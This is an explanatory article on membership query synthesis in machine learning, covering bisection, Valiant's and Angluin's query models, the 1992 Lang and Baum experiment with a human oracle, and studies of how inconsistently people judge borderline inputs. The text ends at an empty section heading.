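# Invented queries that people cannot answer: membership query synthesis and the human oracle

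## What is a membership query, and why would a learner invent its own examples?

Membership query synthesis is a machine learning technique in which an algorithm constructs its own input and asks for the correct answer. It is a form of active learning, in which algorithms choose their own training data. In the 1980s, computer scientists proved that an algorithm that may ask about any input can quickly learn certain rules that are very slow to learn from whatever examples turn up. The proofs apply regardless of who answers, but in practice a person may be unable to make sense of an input that an algorithm has made up, as an experiment with handwritten characters showed in 1992.

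The *concept* is the rule that the algorithm, or *learner*, has to acquire. It sorts inputs into those that belong and those that do not, as the rule "is a 5" sorts images of digits. The *label* of an input is the rule's output for it, written as yes or no, 1 or 0, or positive or negative. The *oracle* is whatever supplies labels on request, which may be a person, a program or a physical experiment. A *membership query* asks the oracle for the label of one input.

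The *input distribution* describes how often each input occurs where people will use the learned rule. A machine that reads postcodes receives many sloppy 5s and almost no random speckle, so a speckled image is an *off-distribution input* for it. The *learned boundary* is the surface where the learner's current model switches from one label to the other. The *intended boundary* is where the person's judgement switches, if it switches at a definite place. Training is supposed to move the learned boundary onto the intended boundary.

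Labels cost money and time, which is the usual reason for letting a learner choose its questions. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, gives the case of speech: marking up a recording word by word can take ten times as long as the recording itself, and marking every phoneme 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours for one minute of talk. His survey distinguishes three ways for a learner to pick what gets a label:

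- **Query synthesis.** The learner constructs the input from scratch. It may ask about any point in the space of possible inputs, whether or not anything like it occurs in the world.
- **Stream-based selection.** Real inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner decides for each whether to request its label or let it pass.
- **Pool-based selection.** The learner starts with a fixed collection of real inputs without labels, compares them, and requests labels for the ones it expects to be most useful.

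### Finding a cut-off by bisection

The standard illustration of what a learner can save by choosing its own examples uses a very simple concept. Each input is a number between 0 and 1, and its label is yes if the number exceeds some cut-off θ and no otherwise. The learner must locate θ to within a small distance ε.

Suppose the learner receives labelled examples drawn uniformly at random from the interval and sets its boundary at the smallest number labelled yes. The boundary is off by less than ε once an example lands in the stretch of width ε just above θ. Each example has a chance of ε of landing there, so the learner needs about 1/ε labels on average, or about a thousand for ε = 1/1024. The chance that n examples all miss the stretch is (1 − ε)^n, which is still about 37% after 1,024 examples and falls to 5% after roughly three thousand.

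Now suppose the learner can choose the numbers, and θ is 0.3. The learner asks about 0.5 and hears yes, so θ lies below 0.5. It asks about 0.25 and hears no, so θ lies between 0.25 and 0.5. It then asks about 0.375 (yes) and 0.3125 (yes). After these four labels, it knows that θ lies between 0.25 and 0.3125, an interval one sixteenth as wide as the original. Each answer halves the interval, so its width after k answers is 1/2^k. Reaching width ε therefore takes about log₂(1/ε) answers, which is ten for ε = 1/1024. For an accuracy of about one in a million, bisection needs twenty labels, compared with about a million for random examples.

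The difference comes from wasted labels. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining possibilities, and a question about the midpoint always does so. Earlier labels usually already settle the answer for a random example: once the learner knows that 0.5 is above the cut-off, learning that 0.8 is also above it adds nothing. The useful questions are therefore near the cut-off, and by the tenth query a learner using bisection is asking about a number no more than 1/1024 away from it.

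The example shows the value of choosing inputs, but not of inventing them. Settles solves the same problem with a pool. The learner collects about 1/ε unlabeled numbers, sorts them and bisects the list, again using about log₂(1/ε) labels. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) points out that a gap between inventing and choosing inputs appears only with richer concepts.

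The other concerns ε, which in the example measures distance along the interval. People usually care about how often the learned rule errs on real inputs, and the two measures coincide only when those inputs are spread evenly. If nearly all real inputs fell in a sliver narrower than 1/1024 around θ, ten queries could leave most of them misclassified. Wang and Dughmi therefore give even the learner that invents its queries a supply of unlabelled real inputs, because an unfavourable distribution could otherwise put all its weight on points the learner never queried.

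### Valiant's protocol

The formal study of such questions goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), which set out to define what it means for a machine to learn a concept without anyone programming it in. Valiant represented a concept as a logical formula over true-or-false variables and gave the learner two routines. EXAMPLES takes no input and returns a random positive example, with each example appearing as often as it does in nature. ORACLE takes a description that the learner has put together, which may leave some variables blank, and returns 1 if everything fitting the description belongs to the concept and 0 if not.

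A class of concepts is learnable if some algorithm will, with high probability, produce a nearly correct rule in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. In Valiant's version, the rule must never accept a negative example and may reject only a small fraction of naturally occurring positive ones. Later writers call this standard, or variations of it, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning.

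One of his theorems shows the two routines working together. It concerns formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which are lists of alternatives, each alternative being a set of conditions that must all hold. In the *monotone* case no condition is a negation. Take as an invented illustration the concept "has wings and feathers, or has fins and scales", with a fifth variable, "is large", that plays no part. The learner begins with an empty rule and calls EXAMPLES, which returns a swan: wings, feathers, large. The rule does not yet cover it, so the learner strips the description down one condition at a time:

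1. It blanks out "wings" and asks ORACLE whether everything large and feathered belongs. The answer is no, so "wings" stays.
2. It blanks out "feathers" and asks about everything large and winged. No again, so "feathers" stays.
3. It blanks out "large" and asks about everything winged and feathered. The answer is yes, so "large" goes.

The learner adds the remaining conditions, "wings and feathers", to its rule as one complete alternative of the concept. It then draws more examples until it finds one the rule doesn't cover, perhaps a salmon, and repeats the procedure. With d alternatives and t variables, the learner calls ORACLE at most d × t times, or ten here. Valiant left open whether the class could be learned from EXAMPLES alone.

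Valiant wrote that in a real system ORACLE "may be a human expert", or else a database of past observations, a deduction system, or some combination of these. He did not discuss whether a human expert could answer every query the algorithm might generate, but his closing remarks suggest a reason for doubt. He argued that teacher and learner need to agree only on natural inputs and that how either classifies unnatural ones is irrelevant. He also suggested that thought experiments about unnatural situations may be meaningless. This is hard to reconcile with an oracle that accepts any description. If two competent people can disagree about an unnatural input without either being wrong, then an answer about that input is not a fact about the concept, but the algorithm will still use it.

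### Angluin's two kinds of query

The name "membership query" and its usual definition come from Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*. She treated a concept as an unknown set L* inside a universe U of possible inputs and compared several kinds of question that a learner might put. Two of them became standard:

- In a **membership query** the learner names an element x of U, and the oracle answers yes if x is in L* and no if it is not.
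- In an **equivalence query** the learner proposes a whole set L as its guess at the concept. The oracle answers yes if the guess is exactly right. Otherwise it returns a counterexample, an element that is in one of the two sets and not in the other. The learner has no say in which counterexample it gets.

She uses poker as an example. The concept is the set of pairs of hands in which the first hand beats the second. In a membership query, the learner asks about two specific hands, say a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the answer is no. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a theory, such as "the first hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value". The same two hands would be a counterexample to that theory, since the first hand contains a pair and loses.

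Angluin doubted that an expert could answer an equivalence query, which asks whether the learner's theory is exactly right, and showed that random labelled examples could replace it. The learner tests its theory against a batch of these examples, treats any mismatch as a counterexample, and accepts the theory if there is none. The accepted theory is then only approximately correct. Random examples can't replace membership queries in this way, because the learner needs the label of the specific input it has chosen.

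Her version of Valiant's procedure for monotone DNF finds a formula with m alternatives and n variables exactly, using at most m + 1 equivalence queries and m × n membership queries. Her learner sets a variable to false where Valiant's leaves it blank. In the bird example, a human oracle would therefore have to rule on a specific animal that the algorithm has made up, a large feathered creature with no wings.

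Such queries also make the regular languages learnable. These are the sets of strings that can be recognised by a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads one symbol at a time. In 1987 Angluin found an algorithm that identifies an unknown automaton in polynomial time using both membership and equivalence queries. Angluin (1990) later proved in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that equivalence queries alone are not enough. Membership queries alone are not enough either. Suppose an automaton accepts only a single password of n binary digits. Each membership query tries one string, and a no rules out only that string, so in the worst case the learner needs 2^n − 1 attempts, which is over a million for a password of twenty digits. One positive example would have revealed the password. Invented queries are poor at finding such an example, but once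 the learner has one, they are good for working out which of its features matter.

A third class is DNF formulas with at most k alternatives, now with negations allowed. Valiant's methods learn them without membership queries in time that grows like n^k, where n is the number of variables. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Steven Rudich added membership queries and replaced n^k with 2^k times a fixed power of n. For a hundred variables and ten alternatives, n^k is 10^20 and 2^k is 1,024. Their result remained the best known until *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues, 2025) reduced the exponent in 2^k from k to roughly the square root of k, up to logarithmic factors.

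In 1991, Angluin and Kharitonov showed in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* that general logical formulas cannot be learned efficiently even with membership queries, provided that certain problems underlying cryptography, such as factoring some kinds of large number, are intractable. Their argument treats a decryption device as the oracle. Some encryption schemes remain secure against an attacker who can have any chosen message decrypted, and a learner with membership queries is in the same position as that attacker. Queries do help with finite automata, where prediction is as hard as certain cryptographic problems without them but takes polynomial time with them.

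### An oracle that is always right

These algorithms all assume that the oracle can label any input the learner presents, and label it correctly. In bisection, a single wrong answer can lead the learner to the wrong value of θ. If θ is 0.3 and the oracle wrongly answers no to the first question, about 0.5, the learner discards the half that contains θ. Every later answer is then a correct yes, and the learner converges on 0.5. The labels never contradict one another, so the learner has no sign of the error.

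For some oracles the assumption is reasonable. Settles describes a "robot scientist", built by Ross King and colleagues, that invents combinations of a yeast mutant and a growth medium, mixes them with a laboratory robot, and observes whether the yeast grows. The instruments may add noise, but yeast can respond to a growth medium without recognising it. The system spent about a hundredth as much on materials as one that picked its experiments at random.

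Angluin was more cautious about people. She thought it reasonable to ask an expert to classify cases generated by a learning system, but doubted that the system could always generate them. For example, a program that had identified the important features of a tumour might have trouble producing a simulated X-ray showing them. She did not ask whether a doctor could read such an image. She also expected answers of every kind to contain errors in practice, some random and some reflecting a consistent ignorance or bias in the informant.

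Eric Baum was more confident, writing in the abstract of *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991) that queries "appear to be available in practice for most problems of interest", for example by appeal to a human expert. He gave an algorithm that uses membership queries and proved that it learns, in polynomial time, neural networks with one hidden layer of up to four threshold units (units that output 1 when a weighted sum of their inputs passes a set level). He also reported that a variant consistently and rapidly learned random networks of this type in tests.

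## What happened when Lang and Baum used a person as the oracle?

Baum soon tested his claim that a human expert could answer queries. In 1990 he and Kevin Lang, a colleague at the NEC Research Institute, had reported that his algorithm did very well with a computer program as the oracle. In 1992 they replaced the program with a person. They presented the resulting paper, *Query Learning Can Work Poorly when a Human Oracle Is Used*, at a neural networks conference in Beijing.

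### How the algorithm finds a hyperplane

The inputs for which a threshold unit's weighted sum exactly equals its set level form a *hyperplane*. This is a line if each input has two numbers, a plane if it has three, and a flat surface of n − 1 dimensions if it has n. Each hidden unit in one of Baum's networks therefore cuts the input space along one hyperplane, and most of the work of learning the network is finding these cuts. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest had shown that finding them from examples alone is NP-hard even for networks with only two hidden units, meaning no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

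Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, describe how a learner with queries gets round this difficulty by locating one hidden unit at a time:

1. The learner takes one positive and one negative example from its training set. Since the target network gives them different outputs, at least one of its hyperplanes must cross the straight line between them.
2. The learner bisects this line as in the search for the cut-off θ, each time keeping the half whose two ends have different labels. After b answers, it has a point on the hyperplane to b binary digits of accuracy.
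3. The learner moves a small distance away from this point and searches its way back to the hyperplane, using a slightly more complicated version of bisection. It does this in different directions until it has n − 1 further points.
4. The learner now has n points, which is enough to fix a hyperplane in n dimensions. It solves n equations in n unknowns to get the weights of the hidden unit.

The learner repeats the procedure with other pairs of examples until it has enough hyperplanes. It can then work out how to combine the hidden units' outputs, which is a much easier problem.

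This takes a lot of answers. If each point takes ten answers and a hyperplane in 200 dimensions takes 200 points, one hyperplane requires about 2,000 answers and a network with thirty hidden units about 60,000. A program can supply these quickly, but a person answering one query per second without a break would need nearly seventeen hours.

### Results with a program as the oracle

Baum and Lang generated target networks with randomly placed hyperplanes and used each network as the oracle for its own concept. Their baseline was backpropagation, which adjusts random initial weights step by step to reduce the errors on labelled examples. On a target with 20 inputs and 20 hidden units, backpropagation reached 97% accuracy in less than a day. On two larger targets, one with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units and one with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units, it ran for 150 hours and got stuck at weights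 that fitted only 90% of the training data. The query algorithm learned either of these to 99% accuracy in 1.5 hours. With 200 inputs and 200 hidden units, it found at least 197 of the hyperplanes in each of five trials and classified at least 98% of new examples correctly.

Only the query algorithm could get labels for points it chose, so the two methods worked from different information. The results still show that the algorithm uses those labels very well when they are correct.

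In two further tests, Baum and Lang had to decide what counted as a correct label. One test concerned parity, or whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Bisection needs inputs between two strings, with values such as 0.5, and parity has no standard definition for these. Baum and Lang therefore took a network known to compute parity on ordinary strings and used its output as the correct label for all other inputs. With 200-bit strings, the learner found only 46 of the 200 hyperplanes but still classified 99.7% of test strings correctly. The hyperplanes it missed separate strings with unusually many or unusually few 1s, which are rare among random strings.

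The other test was the "two spirals" problem, in which the learner has to tell which of two interleaved spirals a dot belongs to. The training set has 194 dots, and Baum and Lang again had to define a label for every point between the dots. The best version of the query method built networks that averaged 54 hidden units and 29 mistakes on 576 test points. Ten networks with 60 hidden units, trained by a form of backpropagation, made between 80 and 125 mistakes, and none fitted the whole training set.

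In both tests, the experimenters had provided a correct label for every invented input in advance. Baum and Lang had no comparable definition of the correct label for images between a handwritten 5 and a handwritten 7, so a person had to judge them.

### Two digits and a mouse

The details of the 1992 experiment come from Bary's 2015 master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Learning Using Local Membership Queries*. She quotes Lang and Baum's description of their interface and lists the methods they compared.

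The learner started with one labelled image of each of two digits, say a 5 and a 7, and had to find a single hyperplane separating images of the two digits. Lang and Baum then measured how well this hyperplane classified other images from their data. This is the simplest case of the 1990 procedure, with one threshold unit to find instead of dozens.

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. An image is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and the points on the line between two images are blends of them. At the midpoint, every pixel has the average of its two brightnesses, so a spot that is black in the 5 and white in the 7 is grey. From one end of the line to the other, the 5 fades out while the 7 fades in. The algorithm has to find the point on the line where the image stops being a 5.

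A direct implementation would have flashed one blend after another on a screen and had the person type a label for each. Lang and Baum thought this would probably lead to errors, so they let the person scan through the images with a mouse and click on one that seemed to lie "right at the edge of recognizability". One click replaced a whole bisection, which would have taken about ten typed labels at the accuracy assumed above. It also changed the person's task from labelling images to finding the place where a digit stopped being recognisable.

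Lang and Baum compared the resulting hyperplane with those from five other methods, none of which used the clicks:

| Method | How it set the hyperplane | Result compared with the query learner |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Adjusted the weights gradually to fit additional labelled digits | Better |
| Perceptron | Adjusted the weights whenever it misclassified one of the additional digits | Better |
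| Simplex | Used linear programming to fit the additional digits | Better |
| Perpendicular bisector | Cut the line between the two starting images at its midpoint, at a right angle | Better |
| Random hyperplane | Passed through the same midpoint at a random angle | Worse |

The first three methods had more real images to work with than the query learner, so their success alone is weak evidence about the quality of the person's answers. The perpendicular bisector is a better comparison because it used only the two images the query learner started with. This hyperplane assigns each new image to whichever of the two is closer. The query learner also had the person's clicks, yet Bary reports that the bisector did significantly better, so the learner would have made fewer mistakes by ignoring the clicks and using the bisector.

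The random hyperplane was an easy baseline to beat. In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. With 200 dimensions, the angle between them is typically within about four degrees of a right angle. A random hyperplane through the midpoint therefore tends to run nearly along the line that joins the two digits, so it separates them poorly. The query learner's better result suggests that the clicks carried some information about the boundary, though perhaps not much. Bary gives the order of the methods but not their error rates, so the size of the gaps is unclear.

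Lang and Baum blamed the question. In Bary's summary, they suggested that finding the boundary pattern lay outside the range of human competence.

### How small errors tilt a hyperplane

Poor human judgement is probably only part of the explanation, because the algorithm can turn small errors in the position of its points into large errors in the angle of the hyperplane. The following figures are invented to illustrate this.

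Suppose the inputs have only two dimensions and the intended boundary is a horizontal line. The learner looks for two points on the line, 0.1 apart horizontally. The person places the left one 0.05 too high and the right one 0.05 too low. A line through these points falls by 0.1 over a horizontal distance of 0.1, so the learned boundary slopes down at 45 degrees. It is almost right near the two points but gets worse further away, where most of the real inputs are likely to be.

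In general, if the points are a distance d apart and the person misplaces them by e in opposite directions, the tangent of the tilt is 2e/d. This formula has several consequences:

- **Spacing matters as much as accuracy.** If the two points were 1 apart instead of 0.1, the same errors would tilt the line by less than six degrees. The 1990 algorithm finds its extra points by making small moves away from the first one, which keeps d small.
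- **Consistent errors do less harm.** If the person places both points 0.05 too high, the learned boundary moves up by 0.05 and stays horizontal. The tilt comes from errors that differ between one point and the next.
- **A program avoids the problem.** After twenty rounds of bisection with a reliable oracle, the error is about a millionth of the length of the original line. If that length is 1, points 0.1 apart then give a tilt of about a thousandth of a degree.

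The errors tilt the boundary more in higher dimensions. A line on a page can tilt in only one way, but a hyperplane in 200 dimensions can tilt in 199 independent directions, and the combined slope is the square root of the sum of the squared slopes. If the errors produce a slope of just 0.1 in each direction, a tilt of less than six degrees, the combined slope is 0.1 × √199, or about 1.4, and the hyperplane is off by about 55 degrees.

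This may be why the perpendicular bisector did better, despite being a crude method. Its angle comes from two real images that are far apart, so it has no small errors to magnify. Lang and Baum used a variation of the original algorithm and may have spaced their points differently, so the effect could have been weaker than in the illustration. But any method that computes a hyperplane from a person's boundary points will be less accurate if those points are close together and the person is inconsistent.

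### Did anyone have to label a blur?

Later accounts of the experiment are usually only a few sentences long, and they differ on what the person had to do. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, write that the algorithm typically asked about "a random-looking blur" midway between a 5 and a 7, and that people answered very inconsistently. In Settles's version, the learner generated images for people to label, and many contained no recognisable symbol, only hybrid characters with no natural meaning. Zhu and Bento (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Active Learning*, say more cautiously that people sometimes could not recognise the images, and they reprint some of the 1992 images beside those from their own method.

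In the passage that Bary quotes, Lang and Baum say they had the person choose an image with the mouse, and the click was the answer. Strictly speaking, this is not a membership query, because the learner did not name a particular input and the person did not give a label. The algorithm was meant to have the learner pick an image and the person try to name it, and readers of these accounts would assume that this is what happened. Even Bary gives the usual version in her introduction, where she attributes the poor results to artificial examples that led to noisy labels, and she describes the interface only later.

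Some of the other differences are easier to reconcile. Settles says Lang and Baum were training a neural network, while Bary describes a linear classifier, but a single threshold unit is both. The "very inconsistent responses" that Angluin and colleagues mention may well have been clicks that did not line up with one another, which is the kind of error that tilts a hyperplane.

The quoted passage is harder to reconcile with Settles's remark that the problem was unexpected. Lang and Baum foresaw that people would make mistakes when labelling blends, and they designed the interface to avoid this. They apparently did not foresee that people would also do badly at pointing to the boundary directly. Unrecognisable images were also to be expected, since the person's instructions were to look for the point where recognition fails.

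If Lang and Baum used the mouse interface throughout, they measured how good a hyperplane the learner could build from people's estimates of where a boundary lies, not how often people mislabel an invented image, because nobody typed any labels. Those estimates were evidently poor, and people had to look at blends of two digits to make them. The retellings are therefore right that images between two digits caused the trouble, but they are less reliable as evidence about how people label such images.

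*Active classification with comparison queries*, a 2017 paper on learners that may ask additional kinds of question, draws a different lesson. It cites the experiment as evidence that an algorithm may perform poorly in practice if it can choose from too rich a set of queries, because human annotators have limited abilities. The argument has some merit, since a learner limited to real digits would never have asked about a blend. However, none of the comparisons that Bary lists varied the range of queries while keeping everything else the same. The experiment shows that one demanding question got poor answers, but not that a large choice of questions is harmful in itself.

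### Bary's objections to the usual conclusion

According to Bary, the experiment led many researchers to conclude that membership queries are not useful in practice. She names Settles among them, but his wording is milder. He calls query synthesis reasonable for many problems and says that labelling arbitrary inputs "can be awkward" for a human annotator. Bary thinks the broader conclusion is unjustified and gives two reasons.

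Her main objection is that people don't ordinarily scan through images to find the boundary between two digits. She argues that it would be easy to think of queries that suit people better, and she is not surprised that such an odd question produced noisy answers. She has a stake in this, since her thesis proposes a more restricted kind of query, but the objection has merit because people read digits every day and almost never have to say where one turns into another. An experiment with a single unusual interface cannot show that people are generally unable to answer invented queries.

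The algorithm might still have failed if the person had typed the labels instead of using a mouse. Suppose that a person can confidently label every blend except those in a band around the boundary that takes up a tenth of the line, and that the true crossing point is in the middle of this band. After five correct answers, bisection has narrowed the search to 1/32 of the line, all of it within the band, so every later question is about an image that the person is unsure of. The easier questions at the start would therefore locate the boundary only roughly, but the algorithm needs a precise position for every point. Angluin and colleagues also note, citing work in cognitive psychology, that people are typically inconsistent about exactly where the boundary of a concept lies.

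The objection is stronger against the broad conclusion than against Lang and Baum's own explanation. They said people could not find the boundary pattern, and Bary agrees that this was the wrong thing to ask. A different algorithm might use queries that are further from the boundary or need less exact answers. Bary reports gains from asking people for extra information about real tweets, which is a far more natural request.

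Her other objection is that the learner made almost no use of ordinary examples. It had two labelled images and the person's answers, and drew no further samples from the data. This departs from the theory the experiment was supposed to put into practice. Valiant's learner calls EXAMPLES as well as ORACLE, and Baum's algorithm learns from both examples and queries. In the 1990 tests, Baum and Lang searched between 30,000 pairs of examples to learn parity. For the largest random networks, they also used 100 random examples per hidden unit to set the output weights.

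Bary is right that this makes the comparison with backpropagation, the perceptron and simplex uneven. A developer who can collect labelled digits would not normally stop at two, and would want to know whether a person's answers to invented queries add anything to a reasonable number of real examples. Lang and Baum's comparison does not show whether they do. A larger sample would also have let the learner check its hyperplane and reject it if it misclassified many known digits.

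The perpendicular bisector is a problem for this objection because it used only the two starting images and still did better than the query learner, a difference that a lack of examples can't explain. More images might have outweighed the misplaced clicks or exposed them as unreliable, but they would not have made the clicks more accurate.

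## Why are invented examples near a boundary so hard for people to judge?

A person can fail to answer a query usefully for three different reasons, which accounts of the 1992 experiment tend to treat as one.

- The input may be *unrecognisable*. If a computer sets every pixel of an image at random, the result is speckle, and nobody can say whether it is a 5 or a 7.
- The input may be *borderline*. A person can see that a hastily written character is a digit and still be unable to decide between a 1 and a 7.
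- The input may be *impossible*. Suppose a program that learns to assess loans asks about an applicant who is six years old and has worked for thirty years. The application is perfectly readable, but no such applicant will ever turn up, and a loan officer has no experience to base an answer on.

An impossible input is less obviously a problem than speckle, and the person may answer anyway. The loan officer might refuse the loan because of the applicant's age or grant it because of the long employment, and the learner would treat either answer as evidence about real applicants.

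A blend of two digits can have all of these faults. Nobody writes blends on envelopes, a blend halfway between the two may not look like any digit, and the algorithm searches for the point where one digit changes into the other.

### Most inputs that a learner can construct show nothing

MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, stores each digit as a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236. Almost all of them look like speckle. In an image of a digit, hundreds of pixels must match their neighbours to form a plain background and connected strokes, and randomly chosen pixels almost never do this.

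Text has a similar problem. Many programs that classify sentences use a "bag of words", which records a sentence's words but not their order. *Textual Membership Queries* (Zarecki and Markovitch, 2018) points out that people can label sentences but not bags of words, and that there is usually no way to turn a bag back into a sentence. The bag "man, dog, cat" does not correspond to any proper sentence, while "man, bites, dog" corresponds to two with opposite meanings. A learner may therefore work out which bag would be most informative but have no sentence to show the person, or have two that should get different labels.

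Lang and Baum's learner started with two real digits rather than picking pixels at random, but the images along the straight line between them were difficult for people to judge.

### Why the average of two typical inputs is not typical

A simplified example shows how far the middle of such a line can be from anything real. Suppose an input consists of 784 numbers, each drawn independently from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The input's length, or distance from the origin, is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.

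The square of each number averages 1, so the squared length averages 784 and the typical length is about 28. The squared length has a standard deviation of √(2 × 784), or about 40, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 for the length itself. Nearly all inputs therefore lie in a thin shell between 26 and 30 from the origin.

When two of these inputs are averaged, each number in the midpoint has a variance of 1/2 instead of 1, because it is the average of two independent numbers. The squared length averages 392, so the typical length is about 19.8. This is 8.2 below the usual length, more than eleven times the spread of 0.7. The chance of drawing an input that short from the original distribution is less than one in 10^30. Even a blend of nine parts of one input to one part of the other has a length of about 25.4, nearly four spreads below the usual length.

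Each of the 784 numbers in the midpoint is well within the normal range, but together they are too small. This does not happen in one dimension, where the midpoint of two ordinary numbers is another ordinary number, so the problem does not appear in the search for the cut-off θ.

The lengths of 28 and 19.8 don't describe real digits, because images are not Gaussian. Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, and most pixels in a scanned digit are close to fully black or fully white. The average of two 5s with nearly identical strokes will also be another 5. But the example shows that real inputs can occupy a thin, curved region, and that a straight line between two points in such a region usually leaves it. In a blend of a 5 and a 7, this shows up as grey pixels, which make the image look like two faint digits on top of each other. A person may be able to name both digits, but has never had to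 decide which of them such an image should count as.

### The learned boundary can be in a different place from the person's

A learner usually looks for useful queries near its learned boundary, where its model is least certain. A person may find those points easy to label. If the model is still poor, a point on its boundary may be an obvious 5 to a person, which makes it an excellent query because the answer is easy and corrects a mistake. But the point may also be noise, which a person cannot label.

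In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) constructed images that pairs of digit-recognition programs classified differently. Starting from random noise, they adjusted the pixels step by step until, for example, one program classified the image with high confidence as a 7 and not a 3, while the other classified it as a 3 and not a 7. At least one program had to be wrong about the finished image.

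What people saw in these images depended on how the programs had been trained. Discriminative models learn only to assign labels to images, while generative models also learn what images of each digit look like. When both programs were ordinary discriminative models, the images were generally meaningless to people, even when one model's training included pictures of things other than digits. When one of the pair was a generative model, the image was almost always a recognisable digit that matched the generative model's label.

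Golan and colleagues then showed 720 of the constructed images and 100 real digits to 30 people. Each person rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be in the image and could rate all ten at zero, so nobody had to find a digit in a meaningless image. The average ratings of the other participants predicted a person's ratings better than any of the nine models did. People evidently shared judgements about these images that the models did not reproduce, although some of that agreement must come from the real digits and from images in which everyone saw nothing.

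Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*. They constructed images that a neural network could not clearly assign to one of two digits, or on which two networks disagreed. They report that earlier methods often produced unrecognisable images, which people labelled almost at random. They therefore added a diffusion model (a generative model that turns noise into an image in small steps) trained on real digits, which kept the results close to handwriting.

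Wei and colleagues also asked separately whether an image was recognisable as a digit and which digit it showed. In a preliminary experiment, 276 people answered "Is this image a digit?" for nearly 20,000 images. The researchers trained a program to predict these answers and used it to filter out images that people would probably reject. Another 246 people then named the digit in 19,943 images, with about six answers per image.

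Almost everyone gave the same answer for about half of the images, even though the researchers had tried to place every image on a network's boundary. Answers for the rest were split to varying degrees, and people took longer on the images they disagreed about. Each image had only six answers, so a careless click could make an easy image look contested.

The researchers also compared each network's uncertainty about an image with the amount of disagreement among people. For one network, the rank correlation was only 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It rose to 0.74 after they trained the network further on people's answers. The low figure may partly be because they kept only images for which the networks' confidence met a set level, which left less variation to correlate. Still, a network that had learned from ordinary labelled digits poorly predicted which of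 these images people would find hard.

The results also varied widely between pairs of digits. Wei and colleagues counted an image as splitting people if at least 10% chose each of the two intended digits and at least 80% chose one or the other. More than 35% of the images between 1 and 7, and of those between 4 and 9, met this standard, but fewer than 3% of those between 7 and 8 did. Recognisable images seem to exist on the boundary between a 1 and a 7, but there may be hardly any between a 7 and an 8. If so, a learner that bisects the line from a 7 to an 8 is searching for a boundary that people have never had reason to draw.

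### Why bisection runs out of answerable questions

Queries on the learned boundary are often easy for people to answer while the model is poor. As training moves this boundary towards the intended one, the easy queries run out, leaving those about inputs on which people are least settled. Bisection reaches this stage after only a few answers.

In the earlier search for a cut-off at θ = 0.3, the person might answer correctly except within a band of width w centred on θ, where the answers are no better than coin tosses. If w is 1/16, the band runs from about 0.27 to 0.33. The learner's first three questions, at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, fall outside the band, so the answers are correct and narrow the search to the interval from 0.25 to 0.375. The next question, at 0.3125, falls inside the band, as do nearly all the questions after it. The learner keeps halving the interval and finishes with a very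 precise number that is more or less a random point in the band.

The interval shrinks to width w after log₂(1/w) correct answers, so only about that many answers carry information:

| Width of the unreliable band | Useful answers | Wasted answers out of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | about 4 | about 16 |
| 1/100 | about 7 | about 13 |
| 1/1,000 | about 10 | about 10 |

A person whose band is ten times narrower gives only about three more useful answers. Random examples run into this problem much less often. If they are spread evenly and w is 1/16, only one in sixteen falls in the band. Bisection avoids the redundant questions that make random examples slow, but most of its labels go to questions that the person can't settle.

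With a single cut-off, this does little damage beyond wasted effort. The learned boundary ends up within about w of θ, and if the person has no firm view about inputs in the band, it hardly matters how the rule classifies them. It does more damage in an algorithm like Baum's, where errors of the same size can tilt a whole hyperplane.

### People are inconsistent about real borderline cases too

A band with sharp edges is a simplification, but psychologists have found something like it in everyday concepts, using only familiar words. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category. The students agreed both times that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. They disagreed about items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

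In total, 17% of the answers went against the majority, and 12% changed between the two sessions, held a month apart. *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) reports these figures and cites a 2006 replication that found 19% and 10%. The 17% and 12% include answers to many easy items, so the rates for borderline items must be higher. Hampton (1998) reanalysed the 1978 data in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* and found that the chance of a yes broadly followed a threshold curve as items became more typical of their category. He attributed some of the departures from the curve to unfamiliar items. Applied to the bisection example, this means that answers gradually become less reliable as the input approaches the boundary.

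Verheyen and colleagues ran a similar test on 60 students with 132 items, most of them chosen for being borderline. After about a month, the students changed 16% of their answers for ordinary categories such as fish and sports, and 19% for improvised ones such as things to rescue from a burning house. Only eight items got the same answer twice from every student, all of them clear members of their category, including trout, tennis, hammers and, for the burning house, people.

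Verheyen and colleagues wanted to know what had changed between the sessions. A student might think of sport as physical effort both times but set a stricter standard the second time, and so drop hiking. Or the student might switch to thinking of sport as competition, and so add chess. The researchers used a statistical model to sort each set of answers into one of two groups by the criterion the student seemed to be using. For 73% of the students, the group changed between sessions for at least one of the six categories.

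This result depends on the model, which allowed for only two criteria in each category. It also concerns changes over a month, not between one query and the next. But if it is right, people can both move their intended boundary and change its shape. A learner that combined answers from two sessions might then be fitting a single surface to points from two boundaries.

### How people judge blended photographs

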